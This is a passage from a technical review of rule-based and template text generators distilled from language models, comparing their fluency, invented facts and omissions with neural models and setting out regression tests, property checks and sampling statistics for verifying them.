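In a regression test, the builder saves a set of inputs with texts that a person has approved, reruns the generator after every edit and lists each text that differs. Here the vowel test changes four of the five phrases, and the editor would see "an European restaurant" among them. The regression test catches this error only if the saved inputs include a European restaurant. The list of foods is fixed, so the builder can save one input for each food.

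The simplest lasting fix is probably to store the right article next to each food in a table. Anyone can check such a table, and correcting one entry can't affect another food. Some of Lango and Dušek's programs import inflect, a Python library that can choose the article. This also helps with names that can't be listed in advance.

Zhang and colleagues use BART to choose the article. It would probably produce the right one before "European", because it was trained on ordinary English text, but if it produced the wrong one, an editor would have no rule to correct.

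Edits by a language model need regression tests too, as the feedback experiment by Kovács and colleagues suggests.

### Writing templates by hand

People who write the rules themselves should understand them, but their rules may not be as good as those extracted from a model. Zhang and colleagues compared TempLM's biography templates with templates written by ten volunteers, who each had thirty minutes. Five wrote templates for biographies of writers and five for biographies of spies. BART chose among the templates in every case, so the comparison was mainly of the templates themselves.

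| Source of the templates | BLEU, writers | BLEU, spies |
|---|---|---|
| One volunteer, on average | 37.3 | 24.9 |
| Five volunteers together | 39.1 | 32.1 |
| TempLM | 44.3 | 34.4 |

Each volunteer wrote about eleven templates, so five of them together had around 55, while TempLM had about ten. TempLM still scored higher on both kinds of biography. For spies, though, its lead over the five volunteers was no larger than the uncertainty in its own score. TempLM also had the advantage of learning from all the examples, while most volunteers read no more than 20.

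One volunteer wrote templates for single sentences and combined them in different orders. This covered many biographies efficiently, and Zhang and colleagues report that it worked well.

The study tested writing templates from scratch, but someone using a language model to build them needs people to read finished templates and correct the bad ones. That is probably easier, since people can see that "married" is missing a "was" without studying 200 examples. The study could have tested this directly by giving the volunteers TempLM's templates to correct.

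### People who don't program

The volunteers came from a computer science department. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, studied 37 non-programmers who built filters to remove YouTube comments they personally didn't want to see. Participants had 15 minutes with each of three methods: labelling examples, writing keyword rules and prompting a language model.

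The rules and the prompts were about equally precise, meaning that the comments they removed were about equally likely to be ones the participant wanted removed. But the rules caught a smaller share of the unwanted comments, by 23 percentage points. A participant could ask the language model to remove violent comments in general, whereas the rules needed a list of words.

Participants found it easiest to see why a filter had made a mistake when it used rules, but they couldn't always correct the mistake. One participant wanted to remove personal attacks on organisations and made two lists, one of insulting phrases and one of words for organisations. Requiring a match from each list didn't work well, because a comment can mention an organisation and insult somebody else.

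More time would probably have helped, because the number of comments the rules caught was still rising at the end of the 15 minutes. But their precision fell during the first five minutes and did not recover. Wang and colleagues observed that people tended to add new categories rather than make existing rules more specific, which took more thought.

The students in Chen and colleagues' study had similar trouble with details, especially cut-off values. They often knew that blood pressure mattered, for example, but not which reading should count as high. On data that fitted the guidelines, the rules students edited were right 71.4% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the rules they could only read. But on the data used to train the original system, the edited rules were right only 59.8% of the time, compared with 78.9% for the read-only rules. Some of that loss was unavoidable because the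 guidelines came from different data.

Suggestions from the software raised the two figures to 75.7% and 69.9% and cut the average editing time from about seven minutes to just over three. The students accepted nine out of ten suggestions, which may mean that they didn't examine every one closely.

The most encouraging evidence comes from hospital laboratories. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes PEIRS, a system that added comments to test results at a Sydney hospital from 1991 to 1995. A trainee pathologist built its roughly 2,000 rules, about 1,800 of them after the system went into daily use. Pacific Knowledge Systems then developed the method commercially. Its customers are pathologists who write their own rules after a few days of training, typically in a minute or two each. Much of this information comes from the company, but the system has been in use for many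 years.

The method requires very little work from the pathologist at any one time. A pathologist who disagrees with a comment on a report has usually already noticed which feature of the results is the reason, and selects it in the software. As the pathologist writes the new rule, the software checks it against earlier reports. If the rule would also change the comment on one of them, the software prompts the pathologist to select another feature that distinguishes the two reports.

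This also avoids most of the reading, because a pathologist needs to look only at the current case. Reading all of the roughly 16,000 rules in the largest set would take 133 hours at 30 seconds each. Another set grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Adding rules took about 28 hours in the first year and ten or fewer in each later year, so the total was at most about 100 hours, or two minutes per rule.

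A text generator could use the same procedure, with an editor correcting one sentence at a time and the software showing which approved sentences would change, though it might be slower. Erudine, a company that no longer exists, used these rules to replace old business software. The appendix includes speculation that building complicated outputs there may have been much harder than choosing a rule's features. Laboratory rules avoid this difficulty because they can attach a complete comment, and whole-sentence templates would avoid it too. The difficulty would remain in a program that combines five facts into one sentence, because the editor would still have to change the code that builds the sentence.

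## What the text gains and loses

The distilled generators are somewhat less fluent than the neural models of their time, though estimates of the gap vary. Most of them invent fewer facts, but results on omissions are mixed.

### How fluent the text is

Zhang and colleagues used only 1,090 training examples for restaurant descriptions, on which TempLM scored 61.5 on BLEU and its teacher, BART, scored 66.2. With the full training set, BART rose slightly to 67.1 while TempLM fell to 57.4, which widened the gap from 4.7 points to 9.7. On biographies they were almost level, with TempLM at 40.3 and BART at 40.8.

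A gap of this size may mean little to readers. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports on a competition in which 20 systems and a baseline described the same kind of restaurant. One entry, TUDA, used handwritten templates. Its BLEU score was about 10 points below the winner's, yet people ranked its overall quality between second and fourth. Across all the systems, BLEU and similar scores correlated only weakly with human judgements (below 0.2). In the 2017 WebNLG competition, according to *An evaluation of template and ML-based generation of user-readable text* (2021), people rated the quality of a template system with some added grammar above that of every other entry except the baseline.

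Experts also judged the two Python generators by answering yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it had grammar errors or was hard to read ("disfluent"). The first three columns of figures come from Warczyński and colleagues, who used 75 inputs, and the last three come from Lango and Dušek, who used 100.

| Texts with | Small rules | Llama 3 | BART | Whole programs | Llama 3.3 | BART |
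|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disfluent wording | 13% | 19% | 16% | 19% | 22% | 20% |
| Major invented facts | 13% | 7% | 33% | 0% | 5% | 40% |
| Minor ones, such as a misspelt name | 4% | 8% | 20% | 0% | 7% | 22% |
| Omissions | 8% | 7% | 19% | 6% | 6% | 25% |
| Repetitions | 3% | 3% | 7% | 2% | 2% | 8% |

Both kinds of rules produced slightly fewer disfluent texts than the prompted Llama models, but the samples were small and the difference was only three or four texts.

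The results were less favourable when Lango and Dušek had Llama 3.3, which also wrote the comparison texts, judge whether each text was grammatical, added facts or omitted any. They used three extra test sets from GEM 2024, a competition for text generators. One contains true facts. In another, the organisers swapped names, so that Lady Gaga might get Barack Obama's year of birth. The third is about invented people and places. In the table, "program" means the programs GPT-4.1 wrote, and the second figure in each cell is for Llama 3.3.

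| Test set | Grammatical (program / Llama) | Additions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 73.4% / 75.2% | 2.9% / 4.4% | 11.1% / 8.0% |
| GEM, true facts | 73.0% / 98.4% | 3.4% / 2.7% | 10.8% / 7.6% |
| GEM, swapped names | 51.7% / 81.8% | 6.9% / 20.9% | 12.8% / 8.0% |
| GEM, invented entities | 73.8% / 93.7% | 3.6% / 1.8% | 9.8% / 9.6% |
| OpenDialKG | 92.3% / 98.5% | 1.3% / 3.0% | 2.2% / 6.3% |

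The experts' and the judge's results are consistent. The experts read only WebNLG texts, and on those the judge also scored the program almost level with Llama. The wide gaps in the judge's scores are on the GEM sets.

On true facts, Llama's score rose from 75.2% on WebNLG to 98.4% on the GEM data, while the program's score barely changed. Lango and Dušek explain that some programs scored lower on GEM because they couldn't handle its date formats, but that can't account for the gap here. Llama's rise is odd because the factual inputs apparently came from WebNLG. Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, matched a sample of them to human-written WebNLG texts. BART and all four sets of programs also scored within half a point of their WebNLG results. Something besides the data probably changed for Llama, perhaps the way a script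 cleaned up its answers, and it is hard to know which of its two scores to trust.

The program did much worse with swapped names. Crashes may be part of the reason, but BART, which has no date-handling code that could crash, fell even further, from 69% to 43%. The judge may have marked some sentences as ungrammatical because they were absurd, although it was prompted to consider only grammar. It was also strict about informal language. On OpenDialKG, it rejected half of BART's texts, even though they reproduced the human speakers' turns almost word for word (BLEU 0.94).

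Rules fared worse in the largest human evaluation, for which Sedoc and colleagues collected more than 62,000 ratings of English texts on a scale from 1 to 7. Among the systems with published results, only RDFpyrealb relied entirely on rules. In SaarLST, rules retrieved suitable examples and a language model then wrote the text. Jobanputra and Demberg (2025), who built SaarLST, report that it ranked first on all four criteria. In this table, "familiar" data resemble WebNLG, and "new" data come from Wikidata, another public database. Higher is better in every column.

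| System and data | No omissions | No additions | Grammar | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDFpyrealb, familiar | 5.72 | 5.47 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| SaarLST, familiar | 5.75 | 5.50 | 5.96 | 5.89 |
| RDFpyrealb, new | 5.42 | 5.00 | 4.18 | 4.39 |
| SaarLST, new | 6.03 | 5.81 | 6.12 | 6.06 |

RDFpyrealb came last for grammar and fluency on both kinds of data. A program written by GPT-4.1 might have done better, but nobody entered one in the competition.

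The form of the question probably matters too. "Aromi is cheap. Aromi is near the Crown Plaza Hotel." is grammatical and easy to read, so an expert who can only answer yes or no has little reason to call it disfluent, but someone rating its flow on a scale from 1 to 7 would surely give it a low mark.

### Where the fluency goes

Suppose that Aromi's record also contains a price range, "cheap", and a customer rating, "3 out of 5". A generator with one template per fact might write:

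> Aromi is a Chinese restaurant. Aromi is in the city centre. Aromi is near the Crown Plaza Hotel. Aromi is cheap. Aromi has a customer rating of 3 out of 5.

A person would be more likely to write:

> Aromi is a cheap Chinese restaurant in the city centre, near the Crown Plaza Hotel. Customers rate it 3 out of 5.

Both versions contain the same five facts and differ mostly in how they join them. The second version puts the price before the food and the two locations after "restaurant". It gives the rating its own sentence because a single sentence with all five facts would be too crowded. Rules have to specify the arrangement for every combination of facts that might occur. If the food is missing, "cheap" has to go directly before "restaurant", and if most of the facts are missing, the rating may fit into the first sentence.

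In the restaurant competition, for example, the winning neural system joined the last two facts about a restaurant called The Cricketers as "It is not family friendly and has a low customer rating." TUDA's templates gave each fact its own sentence: "It has a low customer rating. It is not family friendly." The crowd worker who compared the two texts gave the first 72 points and the second 56, although the facts are identical.

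Pronouns are another difficulty. The stilted text repeats "Aromi" five times, while the natural one uses "it" in the second sentence. But the last thing mentioned before "it" is the hotel. Readers will probably understand that the rating is Aromi's, since the paragraph is about Aromi, but a rule that replaced every repeated name with "it" would sometimes mislead them. Repeating the name is safer but tends to make the text stiff. With people, the rule also has to choose between "he", "she" and "they", often without any information about gender.

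Word forms cause smaller but more noticeable faults. Zhang and colleagues' instructions for their volunteers include a sample text that reads "Joseph Duch is a Andorran writer." In the restaurant competition, the FORGe3 system, which took its templates from delexicalised human descriptions, wrote "with a rating 3 out of 5", omitting "of" after "rating". The template would also have had to supply that word for a value such as "average". Whoever writes a template has to know exactly what form the values will take.

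Unforeseen values can make a sentence strange even when every word form is correct. One of Warczyński and colleagues' published rules describes a company's industry and product. It comes from an example about the web, and its output always ends with "also produces [product] services", so for a brewery the result would be "also produces beer services".

Natural wording sometimes requires human judgement. A human writer might say that Aromi is cheap "but" customers give it "only" 3 out of 5. These words help the text flow, but they also imply that 3 is a poor rating. A builder can write a rule that uses "only" for ratings below 4, but would first have to decide whether that implication is fair. A strict reader might even count "only" as added information.

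### Variety

A generator can write good sentences that are still tiresome to read in bulk. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* measures this by counting the different three-word sequences in each system's descriptions of 630 restaurant records, with the restaurant names removed.

| Source of the descriptions | Different three-word sequences |
|---|---|
| Hand-written templates (TUDA) | 143 |
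| Winning neural system | 507 |
| Templates mined from human descriptions (TR2) | 4,687 |
| People, one description per record | 5,166 |

TUDA's templates had the least variety of any entry, but the neural winner wasn't much closer to the variety of human writing. TR2's mined templates kept most of that variety, so templates don't have to be repetitive. They also seem to have kept the oddities of human writing. TR2 and FORGe3 came last for naturalness, which people rated by judging whether a native speaker could have written the text. TUDA ranked between fifth and tenth. Neural systems that aimed for variety also tended to lose naturalness, so the problem isn't limited to templates.

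Nobody seems to have made the same count for a generator distilled from a language model, but TempLM's design sets a limit. It keeps at most five templates for each combination of fields, so a thousand restaurants with the same four fields would share at most five patterns, and fewer if BART kept choosing the same ones. The Python programs make no random choices unless the language model writes some into them. A builder who wants more variety could ask the teacher model for several paraphrases of each template, but somebody would have to read them all.

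### Invented facts

TempLM's clearest advantage is on unfamiliar names. Zhang and colleagues created 54 records with names that were absent from the training data, such as KFC and Times Square, and read the resulting texts themselves. BART's text was unfaithful for 45 of the 54 records (83%), while TempLM's was never unfaithful. One of BART's texts described Central Park as a restaurant, when the record listed it as the location of a McDonald's. A template can't produce this error because it has separate gaps for the restaurant's name and its location.

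The 83% figure applies to a small network with little training, in a test designed to be difficult. On the ordinary test set of 630 records, an automatic check found an average of six unsupported or contradictory values in BART's texts, and none after Zhang and colleagues trained it on the full dataset. TempLM had none in either case. The check recognises only a list of known phrasings, so it could have missed errors in both systems' texts.

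Lango and Dušek's experts found no invented facts in the 100 texts from the programs written by GPT-4.1, but the model judge marked additions in 2.9% of the program's texts on the full WebNLG test set. Some may be the judge's mistakes, and others may be rare errors that could easily be absent from a sample of 100.

When names were swapped, the judge found unsupported facts in 20.9% of Llama 3.3's texts and 6.9% of the program's. Llama's weights contain a lot of information about real people and places, which probably sometimes overrides a record that contradicts it. The program has no such information, so rules are attractive for data that differ from what a language model is likely to have learned, such as prices that changed last week.

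Turning a language model into code doesn't guarantee fewer inventions, because the result also depends on the teacher model's coding skill. When Llama 3.3 wrote the programs, the judge found additions in 4.9% of the WebNLG texts, about the same as when Llama wrote the texts directly. The programs did worse with invented entities (6.5% against 1.8%) and had a large advantage only with swapped names.

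### How a rule inherits an invention

Warczyński and colleagues' small rules are the main exception to the general pattern. Experts found major invented facts in 13% of the texts the rules produced (about ten texts), compared with 7% (about five) for Llama 3, the model that wrote the rules, and 33% for BART. Warczyński and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate because Llama 3 can make one mistake in an example text and another in the code.

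Each rule has to reproduce its example text almost exactly, including anything the triples don't support. For the synthetic examples, the teacher model writes both the text and the rule, so details it invents in the text can end up in the rule. If the triples state only that Aromi serves Chinese food but the text reads "Aromi is a popular Chinese restaurant", the generated text will describe every restaurant the rule matches as popular. The prompt for the example text forbids extra information, but the later test never compares that text with the triples.

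This probably explains only part of the 13%, because the rules from synthetic examples made so little difference to the automatic scores. Other inventions must have come from the human texts or from the code. One published rule describes people with a birth date, a birthplace, a university and an award. It always puts the words "He won the prestigious" before the award's name, even if the triples describe a woman or a minor award.

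If a language model adds an unsupported fact to one text in twenty, the errors will usually vary from text to text. When one rule in twenty contains such a fact, the number of faulty texts depends on how often the generator uses that rule. A rule for a rare combination might never cause an error, while one that covers 30% of the restaurants would put the same error in 30% of the texts. But an editor can correct all of those texts by deleting one word from the rule.

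The experts found no invented content in the output of Lango and Dušek's programs, possibly because the programs don't have to reproduce any text and the evaluator checks for additions. But GPT-4.1 is also much better at programming than Llama 3, and no experiment has separated the two explanations.

### Facts that go missing

The Python generators leave out facts about as often as a prompted language model does. Experts found omissions in 6% of texts from the whole programs and 6% from Llama 3.3, and in 8% of texts from the small rules, compared with 7% from Llama 3. The model judge found somewhat more omissions in the programs' texts than in Llama's on WebNLG, but fewer on OpenDialKG.

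TempLM leaves out more facts than BART. With the full training set, Zhang and colleagues' check counted 507 omissions for TempLM on the restaurant test set and 111 for BART. Both counts are probably too high because the check misses unusual phrasings, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. Zhang and colleagues pay little attention to omissions because the task doesn't require every fact. The human descriptions in the training data often leave facts out, so BART can learn to do the same, and its incomplete sentences can then become templates.

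This is easy to prevent. All the restaurant records in one of TempLM's groups have the same fields, so a complete template needs a gap for each field. A short script could reject any template that is missing a gap, though some of the rejected templates might be well worded.

Omissions can make a text seem more fluent. In the restaurant competition, a neural system called Sheff2 ranked first for naturalness, which people judged without seeing the record. Its texts were among the shortest, and crowd workers found missing information in about two thirds of them. It ranked last or second to last for overall quality, which people judged after seeing the record. A fluency score is therefore hard to interpret without an omission count for the same texts.

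Older rule-based systems show a similar trade-off. For *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems* (Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi, 2024), people marked each wrong or missing piece of content in 30 WebNLG texts per system. A missing triple counted as three omissions. The table shows the average number of errors per system and fluency ratings out of 100 from an earlier competition.

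| Type of system | Omissions | Additions | Repetitions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rule-based systems | 13.0 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 79.6 |
| Ten trained neural systems | 21.3 | 19.6 | 2.1 | 85.7 |
| GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, prompted | 18.5 | 29.0 | 0.5 | not rated |

The rule-based systems were more accurate on average but less fluent. The neural systems varied widely, from 25 total errors to 86. The one with 25 made fewer errors than any rule-based system and had a fluency rating of 90. So a good neural system could already beat rules on both accuracy and fluency in 2020, at least on data like these.

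### Comparisons with newer models

The tests of distilled rule-based generators used old neural models, namely BART (2019), Llama 3 (2024) and Llama 3.3 (2024). No one appears to have tested these generators against a language model from 2026, so their advantage in faithfulness may well be smaller now.

*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) tested somewhat newer models but no rule-based generators. It cites an earlier finding that 76% to 86% of texts by several models with 7 billion weights contained at least one error. In the paper's own tests, GPT-5.1 counted the errors in each text, including false, unsupported and misleading statements. The last column is for a neural student with 1.7 billion weights, trained on texts written by a larger model.

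| Average errors per text | GPT-4.1 | Qwen 3 32B | Small student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions from Wikidata | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Ice hockey reports | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Weather forecasts | 0.76 | 2.53 | 4.47 |
| Phone descriptions | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Chart captions | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.36 |

GPT-4.1 made only about one error in every eight descriptions it wrote from Wikidata, the task here most similar to WebNLG. It did much worse on weather forecasts, whose inputs run to more than 3,000 tokens. Rules may therefore help more with long tables of numbers than with restaurant records, but such tables also require far more rules, and none of the distilled generators has been tested on them.

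The small student model is a serious alternative to rules on the easier tasks. It made about three errors per hundred hockey reports, and Song and colleagues found that it didn't avoid errors by leaving facts out. A builder who only wants cheap, accurate text might prefer it to templates. But on weather forecasts it made more than four errors per text, and nobody could have predicted those errors by reading its weights.

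## Checking that the generator does what was intended

A builder can check a rule-based generator far more thoroughly than a neural model, but a good score on a test set isn't enough. Reiter (2017), in *How do I Build an NLG System*, recalls BT-Nurse, which wrote shift-handover reports for nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The developers spent a few months debugging it, mostly with stored test data. When nurses tried it on the ward, many of their complaints were about remaining bugs. The hospital had also changed some of its routines since the team collected the data. Reiter adds that average performance is a poor guide to the worst case, such as a report that could harm a baby's care.

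A sensible order for the checks is:

1. Write down what every text must and must not contain.
2. Read all the fixed text.
3. Run the generator on every combination of fields.
4. Generate inputs automatically and test the stated properties on each one.
5. Compare the old and new versions after every edit.
6. Have people read a sample of the output.

People's time is the most expensive part, so it makes sense to let scripts find what they can first.

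### Writing the specification

For restaurant descriptions, a first version needs only three lines:

- Every fact in the record appears in the text exactly once.
- The text asserts nothing else.
- Some content never appears, such as health claims or the word "best".

The second line needs the most work. The small restaurant program adds the word "restaurant", so the specification has to either permit that word or require the record to include the type of establishment. Huidrom and colleagues had to settle many such questions for the people who marked errors in their study. They accepted "plays for" when a footballer's record listed a youth club, and they accepted 1.234 km for 1234 m. But they counted "youth team" for "youth club" as an error, and shortening "AC Hotel Bella Sky Copenhagen" to "Hotel Bella Sky Copenhagen" as both an omission and an addition. A builder might well be more lenient,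 but still has to decide whether "the Crown Plaza" is acceptable for "the Crown Plaza Hotel".

Van Deemter argues in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024) that researchers haven't settled on definitions of hallucination either, and proposes one based on logic. On one logical reading, a text adds nothing if every statement in it follows from the record. The builder still has to specify what background knowledge is allowed. For example, "Aromi serves Asian food" follows from the record only if the builder allows the assumption that Chinese food is Asian.

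Reiter (2018) advises identifying edge cases at this stage and testing them later. For restaurants, these might include a record that lists two foods, or a landmark with its own area. Nobody will think of every case, and Reiter expects users to report some of the missed ones once the system is live.

### Reading the fixed text

A short script can list every piece of quoted text in a program. For the small restaurant program, the list contains little more than "is", "restaurant", "in the", "near" and the two articles. Only "restaurant" conveys a fact by itself. Reading the list alongside the permitted values also shows that the program can produce the clumsy phrase "in the riverside". In a longer program, a leftover value such as "world wide web" would stand out.

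Zhang and colleagues rely on this step when they claim that clean templates guarantee faithful output. *Natural Language Generation* (2025), an overview that shares its title with Reiter's book, goes too far in stating that rule-based and template-based systems "do not suffer from hallucination". The three such systems that Huidrom and colleagues examined averaged about 17 additions in 30 texts. The marking was strict, so some of these may be shortened names, but the counts are well above zero.

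Harmless templates can produce a false text if the program chooses the wrong one. Suppose a generator has two templates, "[name] welcomes families." and "[name] does not welcome families." An inspector would approve both, because each is true of some restaurants. But if the condition for the first is that the record has a familyFriendly field, the program will also use it when the field's value is "no".

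The Associated Press seems to have published a similar mistake in July 2015. Business Insider's *Humans* reports that an automated story said Netflix shares had fallen 71% since the start of the year, when they had more than doubled. Netflix had just split its shares seven for one. The new price of about $98 was 71% below the $338 price at the start of the year, but it should have been compared with a seventh of $338, or about $48. The template for a fall was fine, but the program should have chosen the one for a rise. Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* notes that the agency hadn't yet found the cause, and that the software may have received figures from before the split.

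Values can also change the meaning of a sentence. With Zhang and colleagues' values, the template "[name] is [familyFriendly] and [price]." gives "Aromi is family friendly and cheap." if the place welcomes families. If it doesn't, the template gives "Aromi is not family friendly and cheap", which many readers will take to mean that Aromi isn't cheap. The only fixed words are "is" and "and", so reading the template alone won't reveal the problem. Rounding can have a similar effect. Arria, a company that sells text generation software, warns that a rise from $3.6 million to $3.9 million can come out as "An increase from $4M to $4M".

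Inspectors need to check that each template is true of every record that can trigger it, with every value that can fill its slots. If it is, the output will be faithful to the input.

The input may still be wrong. In June 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* published a story by its program Quakebot about a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara. CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report* explains that the earthquake had happened in 1925. Researchers were correcting its location, and this caused the US Geological Survey to send a false alert that gave the date as 2025. Quakebot's story matched the alert. A rule that rejected any earthquake dated in the future would have stopped the story.

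### Running every combination

The small program has three optional facts, so there are seven combinations with at least one of them. All seven give good sentences for Aromi. The eighth, an empty list, crashes the program because its first line tries to read the subject of a triple, and the list has no triples.

Real restaurant records have eight fields. If the name is always present, the other seven can be present or absent in 128 combinations, of which 109 occur in the training data that Zhang and colleagues used. A generator with templates only for those 109 has none for the other 19, so the builder should test how it handles them before release.

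When fields have only a few possible values, a program can also generate a sentence for every combination of those values. Zhang and colleagues list two values for familyFriendly, six for the customer rating and seven for the price range. Counting "missing" as an additional value for each field gives 3 × 7 × 8 = 168 combinations. Someone who reads all 168 sentences would find the phrase "not family friendly and cheap".

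Counting combinations also shows that even a large test may use few templates. TempLM made no errors on Zhang and colleagues' 54 records with unfamiliar names, but those records all had the same five fields, so they belonged to a single group with at most five templates. The test was fair for BART, which confuses names, but it left about 99% of TempLM's templates unused.

Enumeration doesn't cover inputs outside the list of combinations. In all seven combinations for the small program, every triple is about Aromi and no predicate occurs twice.

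### Generating inputs and testing properties

A test normally needs a correct answer to compare with, and somebody has to write it. A property, such as "every fact appears exactly once", applies to any input, so a program can invent thousands of records and check them all. For the small restaurant program, the specification turns into code almost line by line:

```python
def check(triples):
    text = describe(triples)
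    pattern = text
    for t in triples:
        assert text.count(t.object) == 1       # every fact appears once
        pattern = pattern.replace(t.object, f"[{t.predicate}]")
    pattern = pattern.replace(triples[0].subject, "[name]")
    assert pattern in APPROVED                 # nothing else is asserted
    for word in FORBIDDEN:
        assert word not in text.lower()        # some content never appears
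```

An `assert` line stops the program if its condition is false. The check delexicalises the finished text and looks up the result in a list of approved patterns. The list has only eleven patterns, one for each of the seven combinations plus a version with "an" for each of the four that include a food.

Aromi's record passes. If the test program adds (the Crown Plaza Hotel, area, riverside), the check fails because "city centre" is missing from the text. If it also shuffles the triples and puts the hotel's triple first, the output becomes "the Crown Plaza Hotel is a Chinese restaurant in the city centre near the Crown Plaza Hotel." BART made the same mistake. The readable program makes it because it takes the restaurant's name from whichever triple comes first. Nobody who tested it only with tidy input would notice.

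The invented values should all be different, and preferably nonsense. If the hotel and the restaurant were both in the city centre, one mention would satisfy the check for both facts. With real values, a good text about a Chinese restaurant called Chinese Garden would contain "Chinese" twice.

This check would still miss some errors. It would accept "an European restaurant", because the approved patterns allow either article before any food. In a larger program that could mention both a restaurant's area and a hotel's area, it would miss a swap between the two, since both are labelled [area]. Labels such as [restaurant area] and [hotel area] would fix that. The check also works only when each value appears unchanged in the text, so a generator that turns "1810-03-01" into "1 March 1810" needs a check that converts dates too. If the same person writes both conversions, both may contain the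 same mistake.

Statements that summarise many records need a different kind of property. "Most Chinese restaurants in the city centre are cheap" is true if more than half of the Chinese restaurants there are cheap, which a program can check by counting. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) had language models write sentences of this type about tables, then write Python code to check them. People judged 2,400 of the sentences, and the code's results matched their judgements 91.2% of the time.

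In 172 of the 211 disagreements, the code rejected a true statement. Some of the code treated "most" as "all", or rejected "X or Y" when only one held. In the other 39, the code accepted a false statement, which it did for about 8% of all the false statements. Agreement ranged from 79.7% for the weakest model to 97.5% for the strongest. For a generator with a fixed set of summary sentences, a person could write a few such checks by hand, read them over, and use them for every table.

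### Comparing versions

A regression test like the one for the article repair can now use all the inputs from the previous two steps. With thousands of inputs, one edit may change hundreds of texts, but delexicalising the texts before comparing them makes the list of differences much shorter. If an editor moves the area to the start of the sentence, 500 changed texts may reduce to four changed patterns, and an unintended fifth would be easy to see. If the edit was meant to affect every text of some kind, the editor should also check the list of unchanged texts.

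Generators that vary their wording at random need extra care because two runs of the same version will differ. Reiter suggests listing every possible variation in the test where that is practical. Otherwise, using the same random seed for both versions makes them comparable, though it tests only one variation per input.

Comparing the output of two versions shows only what has changed. If both versions give the hotel's area as the restaurant's, their texts match and the comparison misses the error.

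### How much a few passed tests prove

Programmers often trust code after a handful of successful tests, but few people would trust a prompt on the same evidence. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found some justification for this difference in *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples*. They compared symbolic programs, which a computer executes directly, with prompts, which a language model carries out afresh for each input. Language models wrote 700 of each for 70 tasks, such as recognising valid phone numbers, and the researchers ran each one on about 100 inputs.

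Most of the symbolic programs were either right every time or wrong every time. The prompts' success rates were much more spread out, and many prompts were nearly perfect. A nearly perfect prompt will usually pass three tests, so three passes can't distinguish it from a perfect one. This is less of a problem for symbolic programs, because few of them are nearly perfect.

Bayes' rule makes the argument exact. Let θ be the program's true success rate. After *a* passes and *b* failures,

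P(θ | results) ∝ P(θ) × θ^a × (1 − θ)^b

where P(θ), the prior, describes how common each success rate was before the tests. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After three passes, the probability of each rate is proportional to θ³, and the average is

∫θ⁴ dθ / ∫θ³ dθ = (1/5) / (1/4) = 0.8

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. So the best estimate is that the program will fail one time in five.

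Now suppose an invented prior that is close to all-or-nothing, with 45% of programs always right, 45% always wrong, and the other 10% spread evenly in between.

| True success rate | Before the tests | Chance of three passes | After three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 45% | 1 | 94.7% |
| Always wrong | 45% | 0 | 0% |
| In between | 10% | 0.25 on average | 5.3% |

The expected success rate after the same three passes is now about 0.99 because the prior has changed. If every program either always passed or always failed, a single pass would prove the program correct.

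The calculation assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the tests. The date-format crashes in Lango and Dušek's programs appeared only on the GEM data, and no number of WebNLG tests would have revealed them.

Text generators are also probably not as all-or-nothing as the programs in the study. Zheng and colleagues used tasks with one right answer per input, such as matching a pattern or transforming a list. Lango and Dušek's human evaluators found omissions in 6% of the texts they checked, so the programs as a group were nearly right, which is the case that a few tests can't detect. The small restaurant program is another example, since it works correctly with one subject but fails when there is a second.

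The result probably applies better to one path through a generator than to the whole generator. A single template with a clear condition is either right for nearly all its records or wrong for nearly all of them. Three tests for each of the 109 combinations of fields make 327 tests, which run in seconds. They are much more informative than 327 tests on randomly chosen records, because most of those records would use the common combinations.

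The difference between prompts and symbolic programs may also be shrinking. Zheng and colleagues found that success rates for prompts looked more like those for symbolic programs when the model was GPT-5-mini than when it was the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Both models are now well behind the best ones.

### Having people read a sample

Reiter considers manual checking essential and recommends dividing it among people with different skills. Proofreaders are good at language but may not spot a wrong fact. Testers can compare the text with the data. Subject experts can judge whether the text is useful, but in Reiter's experience they are often bad at checking the language. Developers tend to be poor testers of their own code, so someone else should test it.

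Reviewers miss errors too. According to iMediaEthics (2017), the *Los Angeles Times* stated that an editor reviews every Quakebot story before publication, but the story about the 1925 earthquake was still published.

Even a perfect reviewer can learn only so much from a sample. If a share *p* of all texts contains an error, the chance of reading *n* random texts without finding one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

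p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Texts read, all correct | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 54 | 5.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The row for 54 applies to Zhang and colleagues' test with unfamiliar names. The row for 100 applies to Lango and Dušek's human evaluation, in which experts found no invented facts. Their system's true rate of invented facts could still be about 3%, close to the model judge's figure for the full test set. Lango and Dušek warn that their programs may produce false statements, and they urge thorough testing before deployment.

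Medical researchers face the same problem when nobody in a trial suffers a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the 3/n rule for samples of more than 30, and also advises considering how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. If reviewers of generated text notice only four out of five errors, then finding none in 100 texts is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3.7%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* favours a formula that also works for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limit for 100 clean texts rises from 3.0% to 4.5%.

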